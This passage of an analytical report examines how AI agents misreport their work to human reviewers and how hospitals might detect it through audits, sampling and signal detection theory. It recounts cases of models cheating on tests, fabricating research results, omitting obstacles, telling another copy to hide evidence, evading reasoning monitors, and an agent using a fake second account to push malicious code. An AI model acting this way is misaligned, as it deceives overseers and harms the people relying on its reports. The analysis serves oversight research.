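The best-known early case is the simulated-trading experiment with the insider tip, which Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues published in 2023. The researchers knew the real reason for the trade because they had planted the tip and could read the model's reasoning trace. The simulated manager received only the report. Because the researchers had put the model under pressure, the experiment was little guide to how often this would happen in ordinary work. Since then, developers have found misreporting in tests of models they were about to release, and in July 2026 an agent deceived real people without being instructed to.

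*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) measured how often agents falsely report that a task is finished. The researchers scripted the task, so they knew what remained to be done at each report. Across nine model deployments, the rate of false completion reports was 6.2 per cent under the original conditions. It rose to 64.4 per cent when the researchers removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, although the task was no nearer completion.

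A manager who read only the word "complete" would have been wrong about most of the second group and could not have told which reports to doubt. Even so, the rise is not evidence of strategy as defined here, because the researchers changed what the agent could do but not what anyone could check. An agent might also have thought its part of the work ended at the handover. The researchers made both changes together, so either could have caused the rise.

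Developers run tests of this general kind before they release a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers testing of the company's flagship model, includes a test with a broken search tool in its section on deceptive interactions with users. If testers broke the tool themselves, they know that any report of a successful search is false.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, states that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell short partly in "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done". Digital Trends' *OpenAI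 pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become less inclined to stop before a task was complete. Neither report gives a rate, so it is hard to judge how much worse the model was, but the decision shows that a developer considered inaccurate reporting serious enough to help stop a release.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", in which a blocker is an obstacle that holds up the work. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". This is the closest published parallel to the discharge summary. To show that the omission was strategic, testers would still have to show that it happened less often when the model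 expected someone to check.

Tests for cheating are a poor way to judge whether a model reports its work accurately. Fakti.bg's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати* reports that the security company Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra gamed its score at a rate of only 0.8 per cent across 25 test scenarios, the lowest in the comparison, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8 per cent. A hospital that chose GPT-6.2 Astra for its low rate of cheating would still get a model that was more likely than its predecessor to leave obstacles out of its reports.

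### Cheating in METR's tests

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, could not obtain a reliable result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. It detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden material that described the expected answer.

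METR was trying to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. An evaluator who missed the cheating could therefore have overestimated the time horizon more than twentyfold, though METR considers neither figure robust.

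The model also concealed things, which is closer to misreporting to a person than cheating on a test is. METR observed some misconduct itself and learned of more from OpenAI, which had found incidents by monitoring the model's use inside the company. These included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. R&D World quotes OpenAI's admission that the model had cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

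METR could read the model's reasoning traces, but it did not say in its post which material exposed each case. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says this review did not alter its conclusions.

In September 2026 OpenAI published six more cases. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Cases* lists behaviors including invented data, concealed mismatches and attempts to evade oversight. *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI does not think the industry has solved its problems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. A company preparing to sell more capable models has little commercial reason to exaggerate these problems, which makes the admission more credible. But the cases come from a developer with far more access to its models than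 any hospital has.

### The student and the malicious code

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to deceive human reviewers outside the laboratory, and they stopped it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity exercise with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public software project. The agent then used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve it.

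AISI credits a human maintainer with catching the code, but according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, an outsider, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, had warned the maintainer that the change contained malware. The agent altered the code, claimed that the malicious part was accidentally left over from private testing, and kept asking for approval. A second account controlled by the agent joined the discussion and claimed to have reviewed the change independently.

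The student did not know he was arguing with an AI, and the two accounts made him begin to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code on an isolated system, used Anthropic's Claude to help assess it, and confirmed he had been right. The maintainer closed the request on security grounds.

This case best fits the definition of strategic misrepresentation. Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning from AISI's technical report, in which the agent plans to delay the second account's comment so that "it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". It chose the timing to influence the people reviewing the code. AISI cannot say to what extent the agent believed the situation was fictional, but the maintainer faced a false endorsement either way.

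AISI had also given the agent a very hard task. In some runs, a faulty prompt wrongly led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the intended limits. AISI doubts this fully explains the deception, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had the necessary instructions.

AISI itself did not notice the deception until 28 July, three days after the activity began, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff stopped the tests within an hour and then searched the transcripts of all 122 runs. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

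The student's success is evidence that a person can detect strategic misrepresentation, even under pressure from a false second opinion. But he had the code, could run it safely and could take his time. People who maintain public software also expect that strangers may submit something harmful. The nurse has only a summary from a tool her employer has told her to use. The maintainer also might not have caught the code without a warning from someone who had no duty to look. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

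### Who noticed, and from what material

| Case | Who noticed | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Email reported as deleted (Shapira and colleagues) | The agent's owner | The mailbox on the provider's website |
| Simulated trading, 2023 | The experimenters | A planted tip and the reasoning trace |
| False completion reports (*The Unreliable Progress Bar*) | The researchers | A planned test with a scripted task |
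| Cheating and concealment by GPT-5.6 Sol (METR) | METR and OpenAI | Tests and monitoring of internal use; exact material not stated for each case |
| Inaccurate reports by GPT-6.1 Astra (Rai) | OpenAI | Internal tests |
| Malicious code and false endorsement (AISI, SC Media) | A student, and separately AISI | The code itself; network traffic, then transcripts |

Only the student worked mainly from what the agent had submitted, and that submission was everything he had to judge. The others had an independent record, a test whose answer they already knew, or access to the system's internal workings. A nurse could have an independent record if the hospital gave her the laboratory file and the time to read it. The hospital or the provider would have to arrange the other two.

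### No case from a hospital, bank or employer

None of these cases comes from credit, hiring, benefits or clinical care. Rai mentions that an experimental OpenAI model accessed an Australian health system database without authorisation, but the incident did not involve advice to a clinician. Cases may exist in hospital complaint files or court papers, but the best-documented incidents all involve software work, research or office tasks. This could mean that systems in the regulated fields don't mislead their reviewers, or that nobody there could detect it when they did.

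The first explanation is plausible. Many systems in these fields use fixed formulas that cannot adapt to a reviewer. Those that use language models often have a short, easy task, such as summarising a file, whereas the Mythos 5 agent faced a problem it may have had reason to think impossible. An assistant also has less reason to omit bad results if its developers never trained it on approvals. But Nannini and colleagues report that companies are already deploying agents at scale in recruitment and clinical decision support, so a lack of use cannot fully explain the absence of reported cases.

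The second explanation follows from how people discovered the known cases. An employer who rejects an applicant because a summary left out her best qualification never sees how well she would have done the job. A bank does not learn whether someone it refused would have repaid the loan. Hospitals have a better chance of noticing an error, because a patient with dangerously high potassium may return within days. Even then, the staff would probably blame the nurse and never test the assistant.

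The silence is therefore only weak evidence that these systems are honest. The evidence would be much stronger if hospitals regularly compared summaries with full records and found no pattern in what was missing.

### Undetected cases leave no report

Published cases can also overstate the problem. Testers look for failures, remove safeguards and set tasks that ordinary users would not. AISI stresses that the great majority of its 122 runs went as intended and that it cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Nobody can calculate a rate for hospitals from incidents chosen because something went wrong.

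The opposite bias, toward missing cases, is harder to correct because a deception that succeeds completely produces no incident report, and a developer may keep quiet about one it has found. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers, and reconstructed the deleted pages from its edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar conduct that nobody noticed at the time.

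This makes trends hard to interpret. Suppose a hospital's assistant produces 20 misleading summaries in a year and the hospital detects 10. If the hospital detects only two the next year, it can't tell from its incident log whether the assistant improved and produced just four, or produced 20 again and became harder to catch.

METR makes a similar point about GPT-5.6 Sol. It finds the model's overt cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies, and says that if future models show much less visible misconduct, that could be a reason for more concern. The first inference is rather generous, since catching clumsy deception is little evidence that a developer would catch skilful deception. The second is a sound warning, but it leaves the public unable to tell whether a drop in visible misconduct is good or bad news. METR accepts that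 an ordinary pre-release test cannot settle the question, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Two later findings make the warning more pressing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Apollo Research, another testing organisation, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was far less likely than the previous model to state that it was being tested. It may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised them without writing that it had. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning trace. A developer that relied on those monitors could record fewer incidents even if the model misled people just as often.

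## Theory: what detection rates and sampling arithmetic imply

An incident log cannot show how many misleading outputs reviewers missed, but we can calculate how that number depends on where the errors fall, how rare they are and what reviewers can check the outputs against.

### Hit rates, false alarms and the threshold for objecting

A nurse who rejects every AI recommendation to discharge a patient will stop every unsafe discharge, but she will also keep every healthy patient in hospital. Her hit rate, the share of bad outputs she flags, therefore means little without her false-alarm rate, the share of good outputs she flags. Signal detection theory uses both rates to measure separately how well someone distinguishes bad outputs from good ones and how readily she objects. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying the theory to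 people who oversee AI and extends it to unfair outputs, for which someone must first choose a standard of fairness.

In this theory, each summary gives the nurse some amount of evidence that something is wrong, and she objects when the amount exceeds her threshold. Bad summaries give more evidence on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in units of the groups' spread. A second quantity, c, locates her threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that must decide when to act, gives the standard formulas:

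d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal, or bell-shaped, curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. A nurse who guessed would flag good and bad summaries equally often, and her d′ would be 0. A positive c means a nurse is reluctant to object.

A hit rate alone is a poor measure of oversight, because a reviewer can catch nearly every bad decision and still reject many good ones. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The models caught at least 99.3 per cent of the bad recommendations, with or without a long account of how the assistant had checked its work. But as that account grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations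 that one model rejected rose from 58 to 96 per cent. The experiment did not test human reviewers or concealed errors, since the evidence against each bad recommendation was always on the screen.

### The same reviewer with the errors moved

Suppose the discharge assistant makes 10,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. Half the cases are easy to check, and the nurse flags 90 per cent of the errors in them. The other half are hard to check, and she flags only 10 per cent of the errors in them. She also flags 5 per cent of the correct recommendations.

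If 100 errors fall at random, about 50 are in easy cases, where the reviewer catches 45, and about 50 are in hard cases, where she catches five. If all 100 are in hard cases, she catches ten.

| | Errors fall at random | Errors only in hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 100 | 50 | 10 |
| False alarms | 495 | 495 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 9% | about 2% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | about 1.6 | about 0.4 |
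| Threshold, c | about 0.8 | about 1.5 |
| Review time at two minutes each | about 333 hours | about 333 hours |

The nurse is equally skilled, careful and willing to object in both columns. Her measured sensitivity, d′, falls because it depends on the errors as well as on her. Her c rises because the formula measures her threshold from a midpoint that has moved. A manager who calculated these figures from ward data could wrongly conclude that she had become less careful and less willing to object.

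The hospital could also conclude that the assistant had improved, because confirmed errors fall from 50 to 10. The number of flags the nurse raises falls only from 545 to 505, which nobody would notice.

She could compensate by objecting more readily, but at a d′ of 0.4, catching half the errors in the hard cases would mean flagging about 36 per cent of the good recommendations, or some 3,500 patients who could safely go home. That might still be worthwhile if a second look takes little effort and a missed error can kill. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out how the best threshold depends on the error rate, the detector's sensitivity and the relative harm of the possible outcomes. Choosing that threshold would make the best use of her poor evidence but would not improve it.

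Errors can concentrate in the hard cases without any strategy, because a record that confuses a nurse may also confuse the assistant. Training on the nurse's approvals could have the same result, even if the assistant never models her weaknesses. She rejects the errors she catches, so training discourages errors of that kind but not the ones she misses.

This affects how authorities should test compliance with Article 14. If researchers ran the kind of experiment that *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes and planted errors at random, they could measure a d′ of 1.6 for a nurse whose d′ on the ward was 0.4. To avoid this, they would need to plant errors where a system that had learned from approvals would probably leave them.

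### Rare errors and additional reviewers

The example keeps the nurse's rates the same however rare errors are, which is optimistic. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for a target, such as a weapon in a bag. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. If a nurse with a d′ of 1.6 became cautious enough to cut her false-alarm rate from 5 to 2 per cent, her hit rate would fall from 50 to about 34 per cent.

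The shift may be smaller on a ward. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which suggests publication bias, and reading a summary is a different task from searching an image. Nurses also rarely find out immediately whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people got this feedback after every trial, probably because it kept confirming that there was nothing to find.

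Adding reviewers does not always help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that combining people's judgments usually reduced misses, but not in a condition where individuals missed more than half of the rare items. The arithmetic of voting explains why. If three nurses judged independently and the majority decided, they would catch about 97 per cent of errors in the easy cases but only 3 per cent in the hard ones, where a single nurse catches 10 per cent. If one objection were enough to stop a discharge, they would catch 27 per cent in the hard cases, but their false-alarm rate would rise from 5 to 14 per cent.

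Article 14's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match resembles the second arrangement, because either person can block the match. But even these modest gains assume that reviewers make errors independently, and three nurses who read the same summary will all miss a potassium result that it omits.

### How true statements can mislead

Besides leaving out a single result, an assistant can mislead without writing anything false by selecting only reassuring findings or by playing down a worrying one. Suppose a patient's record contains twelve findings, ten reassuring and two worrying, and the summary has room for five. If the assistant chooses five reassuring ones, a check against the record will find each one accurate, yet together they give the nurse a false picture. The assistant could also include the potassium result but describe 6.1 as "above the normal range" at the end of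 a paragraph about the patient's good appetite.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that the only way to find an omission in a legal document drafted by AI is to redo the work. That is slightly too strict for a hospital, where a reviewer with a printout of abnormal results would notice the missing potassium result in seconds. The claim does hold for omitted information that nobody has thought to list.

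Omissions are not always harder for people to find than false statements. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which doctors caught a quarter to a third of each type of error in AI-drafted messages to patients. The 10 per cent hit rate for hard cases is therefore an assumption about an unfavourable situation, not a measured rate for omissions.

One selective summary proves little, because an assistant that picked five of the twelve findings at random would leave out both worrying ones about 32 per cent of the time. The chance of doing so for three such patients in a row is about 3 per cent. A reviewer can therefore detect selective emphasis after very few cases, but only by comparing the summaries with the full records.

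### Auditing a random sample

An auditor can make that comparison for a random sample of cases. Let p be the share of summaries that are wrong and h the chance that a re-check exposes an error when there is one. Each sampled case then has a probability of p × h of revealing an error, and the probability that n cases reveal none is (1 − p·h)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error, the auditor needs this probability to be no more than 0.05, which gives:

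n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p·h)

Suppose 1 per cent of summaries are wrong (p = 0.01) and the auditor wants a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one error. If she compares the summaries with the laboratory's own file and this exposes every error, the detection rate h is 1 and she needs 299 cases. If she re-reads only the assistant's summaries and catches one error in ten, h is 0.1 and she needs 2,995. The number of cases needed is approximately 3 divided by p × h, so a check that catches a tenth as many errors requires about ten times as many cases.

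Veterinary authorities reason in the same way when they want to show that cattle are free of an infection. They assume that the infection is present at some low rate and calculate how likely a sample would be to contain no positive test (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024, *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*). A clean sample supports the conclusion that the true rate is below the assumed one, but cannot prove that it is zero. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* points out that one positive result does not show that the true rate is above the assumed one.

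A clean sample also does not make it 95 per cent certain that the system is sound. A hospital might have good reason to think there is a 90 per cent chance that its assistant gets 1 per cent of summaries wrong and a 10 per cent chance that it makes no errors. After 299 clean cases, the probability of the 1 per cent error rate would still be about 31 per cent.

Random audits resist selective placement because every case has the same chance of selection. Moving all the errors into hard cases changes the nurse's hit rate but not the share of errors in the sample, and the auditor can easily check those cases against the laboratory file. The auditor loses both advantages if she works from the assistant's summary, because a system that has learned to mislead the nurse may mislead her too.

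The sample also has to come from the whole hospital. If an assistant has learned that one ward approves almost anything, auditors who visit only a few wards may miss that ward. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) corrects for sampling in groups by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of cases from each group and ρ measures how alike cases in the same group are. With 30 cases per ward and a ρ of 0.1, the required sample rises from 299 cases to roughly 1,170. Stevenson presents this formula for estimating proportions, so it is only a rough guide for the audit.

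Audits fail if the assistant can tell which cases the auditors will examine, for example because audits always fall on Mondays or because its instructions mention the audit. If the assistant then reduced its omissions in those cases from 1 to 0.1 per cent, the auditors would need 2,995 cases even with the laboratory file. If it stopped omitting anything in those cases, no sample would be large enough. The best protection is to draw the cases after the assistant has finished the summaries. The auditors would still need a record that the assistant has not written or filtered.

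*From Process to Evidence* objects to all statistical reasoning about generated documents, arguing that each document is a particular piece of writing and that a judgment about one does not generalise to others. The objection is fair when someone infers from other cases that a particular summary is adequate. It is weaker against an audit of a defined error, such as omitting a potassium level above 6.0, because auditors can count that error across thousands of summaries. Such an audit would miss a summary that gave the figure but played it down.

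An audit also protects few patients directly. A sample of 299 cases would contain about three of the 100 errors, whereas the nurse catches between ten and 50. The audit would take about 50 hours at ten minutes per case, and it would mainly help the supervisor who can suspend the assistant.

### Knowing that an output is wrong without knowing why

Imagine one assistant that often fails to read laboratory tables and another that reads them correctly but has learned to leave out bad results. Suppose that, for any given patient, both would write the same summaries with the same probabilities. Bayes' rule says how a reviewer should update her suspicion:

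odds of misleading after reading = odds before reading × P(summaries if misleading) / P(summaries if incompetent)

The two probabilities are equal, so the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. They would still be the same after 10,000 summaries, and more training would not help her.

Real systems may not match so exactly. An assistant that reads tables badly should also omit some reassuring results. If it omitted good and bad results equally often, the chance that five omissions were all bad results would be 1 in 32. But an honest assistant that had learned to write from optimistic summaries might show the same pattern. Telling these explanations apart requires changing the conditions, for instance by announcing a check, or examining the system's training or internal workings.

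Correctly identifying a fault does not reveal its cause. Chen and colleagues found that in 98 per cent of the cases where an AI reviewer rejected a bad recommendation, it also named the requirement the recommendation broke. A nurse who writes "potassium missing" has likewise named the fault, but she still can't tell whether the assistant overlooked the result or withheld it. In experiments, people often confuse mistakes with deceit.

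The nurse should stop the discharge whatever the cause, but the cause matters when the hospital decides what to do about the assistant. Retraining it on her corrections, like the feedback mechanism suggested for recruiters, is safe only if the assistant is honest. Accuracy measured before purchase reasonably predicts how an honest system will perform on similar patients, but it is a poor guide to a system that behaves differently when it expects a check.

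Some remedies work even when the cause of the fault is unknown. For example, showing abnormal laboratory results directly to the nurse would help whichever fault the assistant had. A hospital that cannot establish the cause would do well to start with that display and to avoid remedies that depend on the assistant being honest.

### Whether audits could deter misrepresentation

Audits would be more valuable if the prospect of one made the assistant more honest. Game theorists study this problem with inspection games, in which one party decides whether to break a rule and another decides whether to check. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as a statistical test on data that the inspected party can manipulate. The nurse is in a similar position when she reads a summary.

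Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, describe a simple version. A citizen gains from a crime but pays a larger penalty if an inspector checks. Checking costs the inspector something, and catching a crime earns a reward. If inspectors always checked, nobody would commit crimes and checking would be a waste. If they never checked, everybody would. The only stable solution has both sides choosing at random:

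crime rate = cost of checking / reward for a catch

inspection rate = gain from crime / penalty

Suppose that on the ward a full check takes ten minutes and catching an omission is worth 500 minutes of the nurse's time. The omission rate then settles at 2 per cent. If the penalty for an omission is 20 times the gain, nurses check 5 per cent of cases. Doubling the penalty halves the checking to 2.5 per cent, but the omission rate stays at 2 per cent. If it fell lower, checking would no longer be worth the nurses' time, so they would check less, and the expected gain from an omission would again exceed the expected penalty.

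The same ratio appears without any strategic opponent. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) considers a reviewer of a financial brief with nine figures. Each figure takes three minutes to look up, and a missed error wastes ten hours. Looking up all nine takes 27 minutes, so it saves time on average only if the chance that the brief contains an error is above 27/600, or 4.5 per cent. In a test, an AI reviewer that knew the true error rate checked more as the rate rose, though not in the way the theory predicted. If only 1 per cent of briefs contain an error, a reviewer who considers only time has no reason to check everything, which benefits a system that only rarely misleads.

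A legal duty can change the parties' incentives by fixing the amount of checking in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows that an inspector does better by committing to a random schedule, because the inspected party then complies as long as inspections remain. With two periods, one inspection left and a penalty as large as the gain from breaking the rule, the inspector should inspect in the first period with a probability of one third. If she does inspect then, the other party sees that no inspections remain and can break the rule freely in the second period. A hospital should therefore avoid a fixed quota that may run out before the end of the quarter. It could instead select each case independently with a probability of 3 per cent, so that nobody can use past audits to predict the next one.

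Deterrence also depends on the quality of the check, and *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) includes inspection efficiency in its version of the game. With h as before, misleading is no longer worthwhile when the audit rate × h × the penalty exceeds the gain. If the hospital audits 3 per cent of cases against the laboratory file, the penalty must be more than 33 times the gain. If it instead re-reads the summaries for those cases, with an h of 0.1, the penalty must be more than 330 times the gain. False alarms also complicate deterrence, but Avenhaus and Okada (1992) conclude in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* that an inspector who announces the procedure can still induce compliance under reasonable assumptions.

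All of this assumes that the inspected party responds to incentives. A fixed scoring formula does not, and a language model does not learn from a penalty once its developers have stopped training it. The model may also have no record that an auditor ever caught it. Announcing an audit could still change its behavior. An assistant that reports more potassium results when its instructions mention a pharmacist may well do the same when they mention an audit, but one that omits bad results whatever its instructions say will not.

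Penalties can work if developers use audit results in further training. Ishikawa and Fontanari also model players who copy more successful players instead of choosing rationally. In very large populations of these players, crime and inspection rise and fall in cycles instead of settling. If inspectors are extremely scarce and crime starts out rare, inspection dies out and crime takes over. This result requires that inspectors can stop inspecting, which a legal duty to audit would prevent. But the model concerns citizens and police, and training a language model may not follow the same dynamics.

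Training also penalises only the misrepresentation that auditors find. If auditors only re-read the assistant's summaries, the assistant can avoid penalties either by reporting bad results or by hiding them better. Hiding a result no longer helps if auditors compare a random selection of summaries with the laboratory file after the assistant has written them.

The provider is the party most likely to respond to ordinary incentives, because it can lose contracts or pay fines. It can also retrain or withdraw the assistant. Penalties can deter the provider even if the assistant does not understand them, but the hospital has to find the omissions first.

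## Experiments with systems that are honestly wrong

The hit rates in the discharge example were assumptions. Measured hit rates come mainly from experiments on automation bias, in which researchers show professionals wrong advice and count how often they follow it. In some experiments, a real system produced the errors without tailoring them to the reader. In others, researchers planted the errors, usually without choosing ones that were hard to spot. The reviewer's task in these experiments is therefore easier than detecting strategic misrepresentation, yet trained people still often miss the errors.

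### What dermatologists did with wrong answers

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, an assistant that searches medical texts and gives an answer together with the passages it used. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first chose an answer alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and decided whether to keep or change their own. The researchers did not mention in the invitation that CORA would sometimes be wrong, and they did not reveal during the session which answers were right.

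Across 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse. With CORA's help, they corrected 110 wrong answers, but they also abandoned 23 right ones.

The published counts can also be used to calculate physicians' accuracy separately for CORA's right and wrong answers. Accuracy rose from 73 to 90 per cent in the 644 decisions where CORA was right, and fell from 52 to 34 per cent in the 92 where it was wrong. The 34 per cent is roughly a hit rate, but it slightly understates how often physicians rejected CORA's wrong answers, because a physician who chose a different wrong answer counts as a failure.

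The physicians' ratings of the passages largely predicted whether they would resist CORA's wrong answers. In 48 decisions, a physician had the right answer before CORA offered a wrong one, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 of them (64.6 per cent). Physicians did so in 23 of 25 cases (92 per cent) when none of the passages seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8 per cent) when at least one did.

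Physicians had some reason to rely on the passages. Those who had started with a wrong answer adopted CORA's correct one in 76.9 per cent of cases when a passage seemed to support it, and in 34.0 per cent when none did. Apparent support was also a fairly good sign that CORA was right. On questions that three physicians rated, its answer was correct 92.9 per cent of the time when most of them saw support for it, and 65.8 per cent otherwise.

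The difference between 92 and 34.8 per cent is large, but it comes from very few decisions. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 79 to 100 per cent and from 17 to 53 per cent. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already inclined to accept it may have rated the passages more generously. The questions with passages that seemed supportive may also have been harder. Perceived support was associated with deference, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the deference the passages caused.

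Even so, the result points to a weakness in this kind of review, because the physicians checked CORA's answer against material that CORA had selected. This worked reasonably well because the system ranked passages by their relevance to the question, not by their effect on the reader. The researchers also had a language model choose which sentences to highlight in each passage without showing it CORA's answer, so the highlighting could not favour that answer.

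A system that had learned from approvals which passages satisfy physicians would not be restricted in this way. It could attach convincing passages to both right and wrong answers, and physicians could then no longer use apparent support to tell them apart. One inference from the experiment is that whoever controls the apparent evidence may control the check, but this was not tested, because nothing in CORA's design adapted the evidence to the reader.

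### Experience and training

Dratsch and colleagues tested in 2023 whether better-qualified reviewers would resist incorrect AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

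When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers, even though all of them could see the image. As Sánchez points out, no patient depended on these readings and the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of products in use, so the figures show that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how often it misleads them at work.

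Experience appeared to protect better against AI errors in two smaller studies. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (weak, bulging spots in an artery) on brain scans. On scans where the AI marked something harmless as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings with AI and 19 of 30 without it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

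Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a similar divide among 20 radiology residents. The residents read invented reports of breast examinations, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. When the estimate contradicted the findings, residents early in their training chose the right next step in 45.3 per cent of cases, down from 77.3 per cent. Advanced residents' accuracy barely changed, from 90.7 to 89.3 per cent, and their confidence in the AI's estimates fell sharply.

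These wrong estimates were conspicuous because they differed from the appropriate ones by between 33 and 80 percentage points and appeared on the same page as the findings that contradicted them. An advanced resident who read a description of a suspicious lump beside a low risk estimate had everything she needed to reject the estimate. The study is good evidence that knowledge protects reviewers when the contradiction is visible, but it provides little evidence about whether knowledge helps when the contradicting fact is absent.

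Another remedy is to train people about AI, which the AI Act encourages through its emphasis on competent overseers. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial with physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each of the 44 participants diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

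According to the trial's report, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the first group scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3 per cent, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The physician's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second. These averages probably understate the damage done by each error, because half the second group's cases contained no errors. Consulting the AI was also voluntary, and about 70 per cent of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

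The trial shows that a course of this kind leaves a good deal of automation bias in place, even though Qazi and colleagues intended the errors to be ones that trained doctors could identify. It cannot show how much the course helped, if at all, because there was no untrained group for comparison.

The problem may also be only partly about machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. If so, teaching a nurse how language models fail would address only part of the problem.

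### Explanations

Under Article 14, overseers are expected to interpret a system's output with the tools available, which often means an explanation from the system itself. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues examined whether explanations help when a model is biased in a consistent direction, such as one that attributes breathlessness to heart failure in every patient above a certain weight. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) report in *AI CONSILIUM* that the biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations did not remove the effect, even though an explanation that highlights the wrong part of an X-ray should reveal the bias.

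This matters for oversight because a consistent bias is the sort of fault an explanation should expose most easily. The result still concerns honest error, and nobody had designed the explanations to conceal the bias.

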